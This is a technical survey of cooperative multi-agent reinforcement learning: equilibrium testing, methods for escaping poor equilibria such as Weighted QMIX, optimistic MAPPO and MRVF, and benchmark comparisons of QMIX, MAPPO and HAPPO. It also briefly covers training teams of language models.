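Albrecht and colleagues describe a test that still works when a network is too large to check history by history. All agents but one are frozen, that one is retrained, and the rise in the team's return is measured on new episodes. If the agents share a network, the retrained agent first needs its own copy. The test is repeated for each agent, and the result is the largest gain. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) proposes such learned best responses as a measure for large zero-sum games.

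A clear gain from retraining shows that the team is not at a Nash equilibrium, but a gain of zero proves little because the retraining may have missed the best response. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) therefore treats the measured gain as a lower bound on the largest possible gain. To tighten the bound, *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three best responses with different methods, keeps the best and averages over 1,000 episodes. For a team that wins about half its battles, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so gains below about 4 points could be noise. *Population-size-Aware Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Games* (2023) checks that the retrained agent has stopped improving.

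The retrained agent's network determines which deviations the test covers. If both robots always lift in the lamp game, retraining one of them gains 2.5 if its network has memory and nothing otherwise. The result also depends on the policy from which retraining starts. At the two junctions, retraining with small gradient steps from always turning right would gain nothing, although the same network could earn 8 more. It is therefore best to retrain the agent both from its existing policy and from scratch, and to include a network with memory.

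No study seems to have published this test for a team trained with QMIX, MAPPO or HAPPO. Researchers usually measure only a cooperative team's return. *Configurable Mirror Descent* (2024) covers several types of game. It measures the distance from the optimum in cooperative games and uses gains from deviating mainly in the other types.

The closest evidence comes from the card game Hanabi. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a search method called SPARTA. In its single-agent version, one player looks for a better action at each move while the others keep their trained policies, which amounts to a unilateral deviation. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) retrains one player's policy during the game, looking three moves ahead. This method started from a team trained with independent Q-learning and did better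 than SPARTA, but further search added little, probably because the team was already very strong. That would fit a team close to an equilibrium, but looking three moves ahead can miss longer deviations.

### How much memory matters in benchmarks

In their 2025 paper, Tessera and colleagues studied a game in which four agents choose actions and are rewarded for predicting each other's choices. Recurrent agents scored 9.97, and memoryless agents that observed nothing scored 9.23 because they had learned fixed conventions. When fixed-policy agents replaced two of the four, the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.62.

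A convention of this kind can be a full Nash equilibrium. If every agent always repeats one action and the others predict it, every prediction is correct and the team is at its optimum, so no agent could gain by deviating, however much memory it had. The failure with new partners is consistent with this because a Nash equilibrium assumes that teammates keep their policies. When the researchers trained agents from scratch alongside two partners that cycled through actions from a random starting point, recurrent agents learned to predict the partners' actions. Memoryless agents did worse, and agents without observations failed.

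Tessera and colleagues (2026) compared recurrent and memoryless teams in 37 benchmark scenarios, using MAPPO and independent PPO without parameter sharing. They trained each team with ten random seeds.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory significantly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple particle tasks | 3 | 3 |
| StarCraft-like battles | 12 | 12 |
| Simulated robots | 5 | 1 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 |
| Overcooked, first version | 5 | 0 |
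| Overcooked, second version | 11 | 0 |

The agents' actions depended on their histories in all 37 scenarios, but memory brought a significant gain in 16. The five scenarios from the first version of Overcooked, a cooking game, are fully observable, so memory helped in half of the other 32, where it could be expected to matter.

Memory could still be useful despite the absence of a significant gain. On a simulated four-legged robot, recurrent teams scored about 1,000 points less than memoryless ones. A recurrent network can represent a memoryless policy by ignoring its memory, so the lower scores came from training.

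These comparisons also give memory to the whole team, whereas a Nash equilibrium only considers changes by one agent at a time. If both robots in the lamp game always wait, the shared reward doesn't increase when only one of them starts remembering the colour, but it increases by 5 when both do.

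## Methods for reaching a better equilibrium

QMIX, MAPPO and HAPPO can all stop at the penalty game's equilibria worth 0 instead of the optimum worth 8, because an agent that tries action 1 alone lowers the payoff to −12. Researchers have tried four kinds of remedy: making agents optimistic about their teammates, coordinating their exploration, letting them choose actions in sequence, and removing the incentive to repeat joint actions the team has already found.

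### Optimism about teammates

Ordinary learners judge an action by its average result, whereas optimistic learners give good results more weight. In the simplest version, a Q-learner changes an estimate only when the new target is higher than the current one. Each agent in the penalty game then learns a value of 8 for action 1 and 0 for the others. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* credits this rule to Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), who proved that it reaches the team optimum in deterministic environments.

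**Weighted QMIX** applies optimism when fitting the joint value. A monotonic function cannot match every payoff, so Rashid and colleagues give less weight to errors on unpromising joint actions. In the idealised version, the best joint action has weight 1 and all others have a smaller weight $\alpha$. On uniform data in the penalty game, the best monotonic fit that selects the optimum has a squared error of 288 without weighting and 28.8 with $\alpha = 0.1$. For the best fit in which both agents rank action 1 last, the error falls only from 320 to 116, so the weighting makes the right choice much easier to tell from the wrong one.

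Because the best joint action is unknown in practice, the algorithm trains a second, unrestricted network $\hat Q$ alongside the monotonic one. It selects the greedy joint action with the monotonic network and uses $\hat Q$ to compute that action's value for the targets. One version, central weighting, gives full weight to the current greedy joint action and to any joint action whose target exceeds the greedy action's value. The other, optimistic weighting, gives full weight to any joint action that the monotonic network underestimates.

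The optimality proof requires

$$\alpha < \frac{\Delta^2 (1-\gamma)^2}{R^2\, k^n},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best joint values, $R$ is the range of rewards and $k^n$ is the number of joint actions. For the penalty game this is 0.018. For ten agents with five actions each, $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same ratio of $\Delta$ to $R$, it is about $1.6 \times 10^{-12}$. Rashid and colleagues used weights between 0.1 and 0.75 in their main experiments and found that StarCraft results got considerably worse if the weight was too low. The proof also overlooks ties, which is why the method can lose the optimum in the two-by-two game.

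In a hunting task with eight predators and a punishment of 2 for attacking alone, both versions of Weighted QMIX learned to hunt together, while QMIX and QPLEX failed. Removing either the weighting or the second network made Weighted QMIX fail too. In StarCraft, it handled long exploration better than QMIX on several maps. On one very hard map, it did worse than QMIX until the researchers changed the design of $\hat Q$.

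**Optimistic MAPPO**, the method proposed in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, replaces every negative advantage with 0. Suppose both agents play action 1 with probability $p$, at most 3/4. With accurate averages, the lead of action 1 over the other actions changes from $32p - 12$ to

$$16p\,(4p-1)(1-p).$$

This is positive above $p = 1/4$, whereas the ordinary threshold is 3/8. Agents that start by choosing uniformly, with $p = 1/3$, therefore move towards the optimum. With a penalty above 20, however, they would again move towards the joint actions worth 0.

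The accompanying proof shows that an optimal policy is a fixed point of the update, so a team that reaches the optimum stays there. Poor equilibria can be fixed points too. For example, if neither agent ever plays action 1, every sampled advantage is 0 and the policies don't change. Ignoring negative advantages also discards data, and the method learned more slowly than the methods it was compared with at the start of training on simulated robots.

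**Pareto Actor-Critic** is more optimistic still. Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht (2022), in *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent assume that its teammates will choose whatever suits its own action best. The value of an action is then

$$\max_{a^{-i}} Q(s, a^i, a^{-i}),$$

which is 8 for action 1 and 0 for the others, however rarely the partner actually plays action 1. If these values are exact and each state has a single best joint action, the agents' separate choices form that joint action. In the XOR game, which has two optima, both actions are worth 1 to each agent and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

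Christianos and colleagues rely on an existing result that, for tabular policies and small learning rates, each update raises the value an agent would obtain with ideal teammates. Computing this value requires a maximum over the teammates' possible actions, which is slow when there are many agents. With ten agents and five actions each, there are $5^9$, or nearly two million, combinations of teammates' actions to compare for each of an agent's own actions. A version that needs less computation adds up values for individual agents and pairs of agents, but it missed the optimum in a three-agent matrix game where all three had to coordinate.

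Assuming perfect teammates at every later step also inflates the critic's estimates. Christianos and colleagues reduced this inflation by using several observed rewards before relying on the assumption, though they admit the change has no theoretical justification. In a foraging task where two agents earned 1 for collecting food together and lost 0.6 for a failed attempt, only Pareto Actor-Critic and its less compute-intensive version earned clearly more than 0.

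The evidence from matrix games is less consistent than these results suggest. In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, repeated 25 times with penalties from 25 to 100, optimistic MAPPO earned the maximum of 250, while MAPPO and HAPPO earned 50. But Christianos and colleagues found that MAPPO reached an optimum of the same game with a penalty of 100. Evidently, implementation details can determine which equilibrium MAPPO reaches.

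### Why random rewards mislead optimists

An optimistic learner cannot distinguish a good result due to its partner's cooperation from one due to luck. Suppose the joint actions without action 1 give a reward of 20 or −20 with equal probability. Their average reward is still 0, so the optimum is unchanged.

- A Q-learner that only raises its estimates learns 20 for actions 2 and 3 and 8 for action 1.
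- Weighted QMIX with optimistic weighting and $\alpha = 0.1$ would, fitting one of these joint actions on its own, value it at 16.4, because high rewards count ten times as much as low ones.
- Optimistic MAPPO, starting from uniform play, gives actions 2 and 3 an average clipped advantage of 8.1 and action 1 only 4.1.

All three methods lead agents to choose the gamble. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explicitly treats optimism as a preference for risk and derives multi-agent policy gradient updates from it. Pareto Actor-Critic is less prone to choosing gambles because it maximises over expected values, and an accurate critic averages out random variation in reward.

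A compromise is to multiply negative advantages by a number between 0 and 1 instead of discarding them. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* reports gains on two tasks for a wide range of these numbers, but leaves tests with random rewards to future work.

### Coordinated exploration

Agents that explore independently rarely explore the same action at the same time. If both agents in the penalty game prefer action 2 and each explores 5% of the time, they try action 1 together, on average, once for every 118 times that only one of them tries it.

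MAVEN, the method of Mahajan and colleagues, makes the team explore together. At the start of each episode, a top-level policy draws a latent variable $z$, which all agents receive. Each value of $z$ has its own monotonic joint value function, and the team acts greedily on that function for the whole episode. The top-level policy learns which values of $z$ bring the highest return. An extra term in the objective rewards behaviour from which a network can infer $z$, to keep different values of $z$ from producing the same behaviour.

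In the penalty game, one value of $z$ could represent "both play action 1" and another "both play action 2", and the top-level policy would only have to compare rewards of 8 and 0. This works only if some value of $z$ comes to represent the optimum. If 16 values each began with an independent random joint action, there would be an 85% chance that at least one began at the optimum. In practice the behaviours share most of their network weights, so their starting joint actions are not independent. Mahajan and colleagues offer no convergence guarantee.

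In the MAVEN experiments, MAVEN reached the best return of 13 in a ten-step matrix game, while QMIX stopped at 10. On a StarCraft map with two corridors, the researchers blocked the short one after five million steps. MAVEN's agents switched to the long corridor, but QMIX's never recovered. In the matrix games of *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, however, MAVEN ended at the same poor equilibria as MAPPO. Even after training, MAVEN's agents need a shared $z$ at the start of every episode.

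**Entropy bonuses** keep policies random for longer. HASAC (heterogeneous-agent soft actor-critic), which Liu, Zhong and colleagues introduced in *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), maximises the return plus $\sigma$ times the agents' entropy. In its exact form it converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which every agent's policy satisfies

$$\pi^i(a^i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\big(Q^i(s,a^i)/\sigma\big)}{\sum_b \exp\big(Q^i(s,b)/\sigma\big)}.$$

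Here $Q^i$ averages over the teammates' actions and includes later entropy bonuses. At a quantal response equilibrium, an agent plays every action but plays better ones more often, whereas at a Nash equilibrium it plays only its best actions. As $\sigma$ shrinks, quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria, though these may be poor ones.

In the penalty game, each agent's probability $p$ of playing action 1 must satisfy $\ln\frac{2p}{1-p} = \frac{32p-12}{\sigma}$, where $\sigma$ is the weight of the entropy bonus. When $\sigma$ is above about 6.75, there is only one solution, and it lies below 1/3. Below that threshold, a solution near the optimum also exists, but the low solution remains. The low solution is 0.197 at $\sigma = 8$, 0.064 at $\sigma = 5$ and 0.001 at $\sigma = 2$. A team that starts with a large $\sigma$ and gradually lowers it follows this solution to a return of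 0. An entropy bonus may help agents discover good joint actions in larger games, but in this game it does not change which action has the higher average return.

### Choosing in sequence during training

The poor equilibria exist because the agents choose independently. Ye and colleagues remove them by turning the team into a single decision-maker. Within each time step, the agents choose in order, each knowing the actions already chosen. Each partial list of actions counts as an extra state, and the reward arrives after the last choice. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process with the same ranking of policies, and any single-agent algorithm can solve it.

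In the penalty game, agent 1 still learns to avoid action 1 at first because agent 2's replies are random. But agent 2 can now learn to answer action 1 with action 1 without changing its other replies. Once agent 2 does this more than 60% of the time, the expected reward for agent 1's action 1 is above 0. Agent 1 then returns to action 1, provided it still tries it occasionally.

The second stage, distillation, trains separate policies to imitate the sequential one. According to Ye and colleagues' Theorem 5.2, if the single-agent algorithm provably finds an optimal policy in every Markov decision process, the whole procedure finds a team optimum in every cooperative Markov game with full observation.

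Distillation can lose reward if the sequential policy is stochastic. In the XOR game, a sequential team can play each of the two optima half the time and always earn 1. The closest independent policies, by the measure Ye and colleagues use, choose each action with probability 0.5 and earn 0.5 on average. A deterministic sequential policy avoids this loss if every agent sees the full state, because each agent can then work out what the others will do.

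The sequence also creates many extra states. With ten agents and five actions each, one original state becomes about 2.4 million, although each choice is among only five actions. Ye and colleagues' practical version, TAD-PPO, uses an attention network to process the earlier actions, so the theorem does not cover it. The theorem also does not cover settings with partial observation.

TAD-PPO found the optimum of the penalty game, while MAPPO ended at joint actions worth 0. Of the methods tested on a set of ten matrix games, only TAD-PPO solved them all. On six StarCraft maps, it beat MAPPO on four and HAPPO on five, with three runs each. One of these maps was designed to draw agents into a poor equilibrium. The team had to concentrate its fire on an exploding enemy, but a weaker enemy stood closer. Shooting the weaker enemy was an equilibrium because a single agent switching targets could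 not prevent the explosion. TAD-PPO left this equilibrium after four million steps, but MAPPO never did. The distilled policies performed about as well as the sequential ones.

### Choosing in sequence after training

Some methods skip distillation and let later agents see earlier choices during execution as well. The joint policy is then autoregressive:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^n \pi^i(a^i \mid s, a^1, \dots, a^{i-1}).$$

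This form can represent any joint distribution, including an even mixture of the two optima in the XOR game, but it requires agents to communicate at every step and wait their turn to act.

The Multi-Agent Transformer (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known example. An encoder reads all the agents' observations, and a decoder produces their actions one by one. Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, explain why its results can depend on the order of the agents. Training assigns each action the advantage of the whole joint action, so an early agent is penalized for a later agent's mistake. In their example, the team earns 100 if both agents choose B and 1 if both choose A, but loses 100 if agent 1 chooses B and agent 2 chooses A. One such failure makes agent 1 less likely to choose B again.

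Zhao and colleagues add that existing proofs for sequential updates guarantee only a Nash equilibrium. In their example, however, the obstacle is exploration. If agent 2 learns to answer B with B, choosing B becomes worth 100 to agent 1. Ye and colleagues use the same mechanism. Other researchers have tried to learn the best order for the agents, but ten agents can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

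Zhao and colleagues remove the order in which agents act. In their Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer (CMAT), the decoder produces a shared vector that summarises the team's plan, and all agents then act at once, based on this vector and the observations. The method needs full observation and a central controller during execution. It did better than the alternatives on most of nine StarCraft, robot and football tasks, and on all nine after an additional round of training.

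The vector is a fixed function of the observations, so in any situation the agents still draw their actions independently. In the penalty game, CMAT can therefore represent the same joint policies as MAPPO, and the equilibria worth 0 remain local optima. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that CMAT is guaranteed to find the optimum. As future work, they suggest drawing the vector at random, which would let the agents' actions depend on each other.

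### Making known payoffs unattractive

Tao and colleagues accept that a monotonic method may choose badly at first and run it several times. Their method, multi-round value factorisation (MRVF), also learns an unrestricted joint value $\hat Q$. The first round fits a monotonic function to $\hat Q$ as usual and produces a greedy joint action $g_1$. Round $k$ then fits only the improvement over the previous choice:

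$$\max\big(\hat Q(s,a) - \hat Q(s, g_{k-1}),\ 0\big).$$

If the agents choose a joint action worth 0 in the first round of the penalty game, the second round's target is 8 for the optimum and 0 for everything else. With the penalties gone, a monotonic function can represent this table exactly, so both agents choose action 1. In a third round, all targets are 0 and the choice is arbitrary. The algorithm keeps the previous choice because the value has not risen.

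The strict-improvement condition of Tao and colleagues requires each joint action to have a strictly higher value than the last, unless the last was optimal. With finitely many joint actions, meeting this condition must lead to the optimum. They show that QMIX, with little exploration, never settles on the worst joint action. After clipping, every joint action that fails to improve on the last one ties for the worst, so QMIX can only settle on one that improves on it.

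The argument assumes exact monotonic fits and accurate values of $\hat Q$. It shows where a round cannot settle, but does not prove that every round settles.

In random games where very few joint actions had positive payoffs, MRVF always found the optimum with three agents and five actions each, and usually found it with five agents and five actions each. With five agents and eight actions each, only 8 of the 32,768 joint actions had positive payoffs. MRVF still did better than the other methods, but it often missed the optimum because it rarely encountered those joint actions.

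In the eight-predator hunting task, all methods did well when there was no punishment for attacking alone. At a punishment of 2, Weighted QMIX still performed adequately. At 5, MRVF had the highest return, while the other methods mostly avoided attacking and earned about 0. The StarCraft results are counts of the scenarios in which each method was among the best or worst, with win rates within five percentage points treated as equal.

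| Method | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| MRVF | 6 | 0 |
| QMIX | 3 | 1 |
| ResQ | 3 | 1 |
| Weighted QMIX | 1 | 2 |
| QPLEX | 1 | 3 |
| QTRAN | 1 | 5 |

During execution, each agent needs the whole team's choice from the previous round. Tao and colleagues compare the rounds to communication. If every agent observes the full state, each can compute all the rounds on its own.

### Which remedies have an optimality proof

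| Method | What the theory establishes | Main conditions | Needed during execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning that only raises estimates | Team optimum | Deterministic environment | Own observations |
| Weighted QMIX | Team optimum | Exact fits, very small weight, no harmful ties | Own observations |
| Optimistic MAPPO | The optimum is a fixed point | Exact advantages | Own observations |
| Pareto Actor-Critic | Better value with ideal teammates | Tabular policies, small steps | Own observations |
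| MAVEN | No guarantee | – | Own observations and a shared $z$ |
| HASAC | Quantal response equilibrium | Exact updates | Own observations |
| Transformation and distillation | Team optimum | Full observation, an optimal single-agent algorithm | Own observations, which must reveal the state |
| Multi-Agent Transformer | Nash equilibrium | Exact sequential updates | All observations and earlier actions |
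| CMAT | No guarantee | – | All observations |
| MRVF | Team optimum after enough rounds | Exact fits and values, every round settles | The team's previous choice |

Transformation and distillation has the strongest theorem, since it covers every finite cooperative Markov game with full observation, including those with random rewards. The theorem does not address how the single-agent algorithm explores, and that algorithm still has to find the best joint action among almost ten million when ten agents have five actions each.

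## What benchmark experiments show

Benchmarks measure a team's average return or how often it wins, not whether it is at a Nash equilibrium. In the penalty game, agents that each play action 1 with probability 0.9 earn 4.32 on average, but they are not at an equilibrium because either one would earn more by always playing action 1. Agents that never play action 1 earn 0 but are at an equilibrium.

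A score is good evidence about equilibrium only if it is close to the maximum. If a team wins 97% of its battles, no agent can raise the win rate by more than 3 percentage points, so the team is at an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 0.03 when the payoff is the probability of winning. A team that wins 77% of its battles could be at an exact equilibrium or far from one. Measured win rates are also noisy. Yu and colleagues played 32 test battles per evaluation, and a team that wins all 32 could still have a true win rate of about 91%.

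In StarCraft, agents earn reward for damage and kills as well as for winning. Tao and colleagues found that on the second version of the StarCraft benchmark, a higher return did not always come with a higher win rate. They argue that return is the better measure there because the agents maximise it.

Neither number measures how well the agents coordinate. *Coordination Matters* (2026) also measures conflicts between agents and forced idle time. When the team in one task grew from three agents to five, QMIX's return did not change significantly, but conflicts and forced idling became more frequent.

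### The benchmarks

Most comparisons of QMIX, MAPPO and HAPPO use these benchmarks:

- The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of battles with one agent per unit. The armies are the same in every battle on a given map.
- SMACv2 randomises the starting positions and unit types, and changes how far units can see and shoot, as *GRASP* (2026) explains.
- Multi-Agent MuJoCo divides a simulated robot among several agents, for example one per leg or joint, which must together make it move.
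- Google Research Football includes short attacking scenes, such as a counterattack, in which the agents try to score against scripted opponents.
- Hanabi, the card game in which players cannot see their own cards, tests whether two to five agents can use each other's hints.

These benchmarks do not test every weakness of the methods. Tao and colleagues show that SMAC's payoffs are nearly monotonic and that SMACv2 uses the same reward design, so QMIX's main restriction does it little harm there. Tessera and colleagues also found that memory brought no significant gain in many of the scenarios they tested.

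### The comparison by HAPPO's developers

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues published a broad comparison of HAPPO with MAPPO and QMIX. The StarCraft scores are median win rates across at least three training runs with different random seeds, and the football scores are average success rates across six runs. All scores in the table are percentages, and each average is calculated from the maps' published scores.

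| Task | HAPPO | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 Marines against 30 | 76.6 | 80.0 | 45.3 |
| 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots | 76.2 | 85.0 | 92.2 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 and 6 | 66.2 | 70.0 | 87.5 |
| Average of 10 SMAC maps | 84.2 | 88.3 | 83.9 |
| Average of 5 SMACv2 maps | 40.4 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Football, pass and shoot | 96.9 | 94.9 | 8.1 |
| Football, easy counterattack | 92.0 | 87.8 | 16.0 |
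| Football, hard counterattack | 88.1 | 77.4 | 3.2 |

The three methods perform similarly on StarCraft overall but differ widely on individual maps. HAPPO scored below MAPPO on 10 of the 15 maps. StarCraft units are mostly alike, so training a separate policy for each agent helps little there. Zhong and colleagues present the result as evidence that HAPPO can remain competitive without parameter sharing.

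HAPPO did better in football, where its largest lead over MAPPO was 10.8 points, in the hard counterattack. That lead is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Football is also closer than StarCraft to the setting the convergence theory assumes, because each player's observations describe the full state, as Yu and colleagues note.

HAPPO outperformed MAPPO most clearly on a simulated humanoid in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where 17 agents control dissimilar body parts. In three runs, MAPPO with a shared network failed completely, while HAPPO trained the humanoid to walk. On five robots with fewer agents, HAPPO was generally better than MAPPO, but not by much.

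Zhong and colleagues also tested HAPPO with parts removed on a walking robot controlled by either two or six agents. HAPPO converged to worse policies when the agents shared a network, especially with six agents, whose roles differ more. Updating the agents in a fixed order worsened both teams' final results. It hurt the two-agent team throughout training but initially helped the six-agent team learn faster.

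HAPPO's developers ran the HAPPO experiments but did not rerun all the competing methods. For StarCraft and football, they used training data supplied by the researchers behind MAPPO and SMACv2, so the scores come from different code, tuned by different people. In football, HAPPO's critic also received a global state that Zhong and colleagues had assembled from the players' observations.

### How tuning and training length change the ranking

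Yu and colleagues earlier compared MAPPO with QMIX after searching equally large sets of settings for both. The better version of MAPPO beat QMIX on 22 of 23 SMAC maps and tied on the other, but it led by more than ten points on only five. In the study's Hanabi tests, which did not include QMIX, MAPPO led VDN by only 0.06 points with two players but by 1.76 with five.

QMIX's scores vary greatly between publications. The table shows its percentage win rates on three SMAC maps. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used QMIX as a baseline for a newer method.

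| Source | 10 mixed units against 12 | 6 Zealots against 24 Zerglings | 6 Hydralisks against 8 Zealots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashid and colleagues, 2020 | 69 | 1 | – |
| Yu and colleagues | 87.5 | 84.4 | 9.4 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 87.5 | 82.8 | 92.2 |
| *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | 92.4 | 37.6 | 12.8 |

The results differ most on the map with Hydralisks. MAPPO leads QMIX by 79 points in Yu and colleagues' results but trails it by 7 in Zhong and colleagues', even though both used the same implementation of QMIX. The likely reason is that Yu and colleagues stopped training after ten million steps, while Zhong and colleagues list 40 million for this map. QMIX's longer runs had a standard deviation of 26 points, so some of them probably did much worse than the median.

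MAPPO's scores also depend on training length. On the map with 10 mixed units against 12, Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO had a win rate of 51.6% when trained for as many steps as RODE, a competing method, and 90.6% after full training. With a slightly different critic input, its win rate rose from 28.1% to 87.5%. Stopping a comparison early can therefore favour the method that learns fastest over the one that eventually performs best.

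### Independent comparisons

In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) tested QMIX, MAPPO and HAPPO on tasks without opponents. They trained each method with five random seeds, took the best policy from late in each run, and averaged the returns. Higher returns are better, but returns from different tasks are not comparable.

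| Task | Agents | QMIX | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging on an 8 × 8 grid | 3 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Foraging on a 30 × 30 grid | 7 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Small warehouse | 4 | 0.01 | 4.14 | 9.69 |
| Covering landmarks | 8 | −6,414 | −5,926 | −6,941 |
| Cooperative Pong | 2 | 199.6 | 13.2 | 25.6 |
| Cooking in a cramped room | 2 | 0 | 280 | 0 |
| Opening doors with pressure plates | 6 | −3,462 | −494 | −585 |

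Of the three methods, MAPPO had the highest average return in 12 of the 21 tasks, QMIX in 7 and HAPPO in 2. HAPPO beat MAPPO in only 5 tasks. MAPPO and MAA2C, a simpler actor-critic method without PPO's clipping, were among the most consistent of the 11 methods in the study. MAA2C did better than MAPPO in the three largest foraging tasks.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that QMIX and QPLEX tend to settle on poor policies as teams grow. This matches QMIX's results in foraging, where it did well with two or three agents on some grids but received almost no reward with five or more.

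The comparison is somewhat unfair to HAPPO, the only method without parameter sharing. Each of its networks learned from only one agent's experience, so HAPPO's failures in foraging may reflect a lack of data and exploration more than its update rule. However, it did best in two of the three warehouse tasks despite the same disadvantage.

The researchers did not tune the methods extensively either. They used default settings for QMIX and MAPPO and the original developers' recommended settings for HAPPO, after preliminary tests showed no significant differences. Given how much tuning changed the StarCraft results, the ranking might change if the methods were tuned thoroughly for each task.

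Papadopoulos and colleagues found that HAPPO took 1.5 to 4 times as long to train as MAPPO, depending on the benchmark. They ran most of their tests without a graphics card. Zhong and colleagues, who used one, had measured only about 8% more time on two robot tasks, where the simulation took up most of the time.

*GRASP*, a more recent paper, reports higher average win rates for MAPPO than for HAPPO on two SMAC maps after ten million steps. MAPPO won 72% of games and HAPPO 51% on the map with 10 mixed units against 12. On the map with 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots, MAPPO won 62% and HAPPO 46%. With only three seeds and standard deviations of 17 to 35 percentage points, these gaps could easily be due to chance. *GRASP*'s own method won 97% and 78%, so neither MAPPO nor HAPPO has the best current result on these maps.

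### Teams of language models

Researchers have begun to train language models with the same kind of shared reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models with 1.7 billion parameters each. In one task, the first model wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the second wrote a detailed one. The reward combined the summaries' lengths, their similarity in style and their use of transition words.

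Their method, MAGRPO, resembles MAPPO without a critic. The models produce a group of $G$ joint responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its return minus the group average:

$$\hat A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{h=1}^{G} R^{(h)}.$$

Both models then update on this shared advantage. MAGRPO does not use clipping because it does not reuse data across updates. In a task with one response per model, subtracting the group average multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$ without changing its direction, so MAGRPO follows the same shared gradient that underlies MAPPO's convergence theory.

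The trained pair reached 94.5% of the maximum return on summaries, compared with 36.7% for a single model. On writing introductions from abstracts, the pair reached 93.1%, compared with 87.7% for two models that wrote one after the other. The alternatives used only prompting, so these results show that training helps, but not that training the models together does.

Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison in *MARFT*, training teams of two to four agents on mathematics and coding, with and without parameter sharing. Both versions had higher average scores than independent PPO in all 24 combinations of benchmark and team size.

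This training can also be unstable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes work in which ordinary group-based updates became unstable with several agents, and rescaling the advantages separately for each agent restored convergence. *MAS-OPD* (2026) already uses MAGRPO as a standard baseline for coding and mathematics. None of these results shows that a team of language models is at an equilibrium.

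### Separate networks or sequential updates?

HAPPO differs from the usual version of MAPPO in two respects: its agents have separate networks, and they update one after another. A higher score for HAPPO could come from either. Four combinations are possible:

| | Simultaneous updates | Sequential updates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | MAPPO as usually run | HAPPO with parameter sharing |
| Separate networks | MAPPO without parameter sharing | HAPPO as usually run |

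The football and humanoid experiments compare the usual versions of MAPPO and HAPPO, which differ both in whether agents share a network and in whether they update simultaneously or sequentially. Zhong and colleagues attribute MAPPO's failure on the humanoid to the difficulty of controlling 17 dissimilar body parts with one policy. Their parameter-sharing test on the walking robot compares HAPPO with and without shared parameters, so it measures the effect of separate networks. Their update-order test compares two kinds of sequential update, and neither test compares sequential updates with simultaneous ones.

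Comparing MAPPO and HAPPO isolates the effect of the update rule only when both use separate networks for each agent. Zhong and colleagues made this comparison on three tasks with a pair of simulated robotic hands, and HAPPO outperformed MAPPO on all three. This is their study's best evidence that sequential updates help, although the MAPPO results again came from other researchers' runs.

*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* made the same comparison within one code base and found no consistent advantage. On the StarCraft map with 27 Marines against 30, HAPPO became unstable, and MAPPO did slightly better than even clip-HAPPO, the version designed to reduce HAPPO's variance. MAPPO did worse than clip-HAPPO on a map with mixed unit types, where 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots face 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots.

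The instability also weakens Zhong and colleagues' claim to have demonstrated that HAPPO's return never falls. They based this claim on the 27-Marine map, where HAPPO improved steadily while the other methods' scores fluctuated. The theoretical guarantee assumes exact advantages, which HAPPO can only estimate, and the two studies' conflicting results on the same map suggest that smooth learning depends on the implementation.

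HATRPO explicitly limits each policy change and checks that the objective improves. It did better than HAPPO on 10 of the 15 StarCraft maps that Zhong and colleagues tested, which suggests that staying closer to the theory can make learning more reliable. But HATRPO's higher win rates could mean that it reached a better equilibrium, came closer to the same one, or learned faster in the available training steps, so they are not evidence about equilibria.
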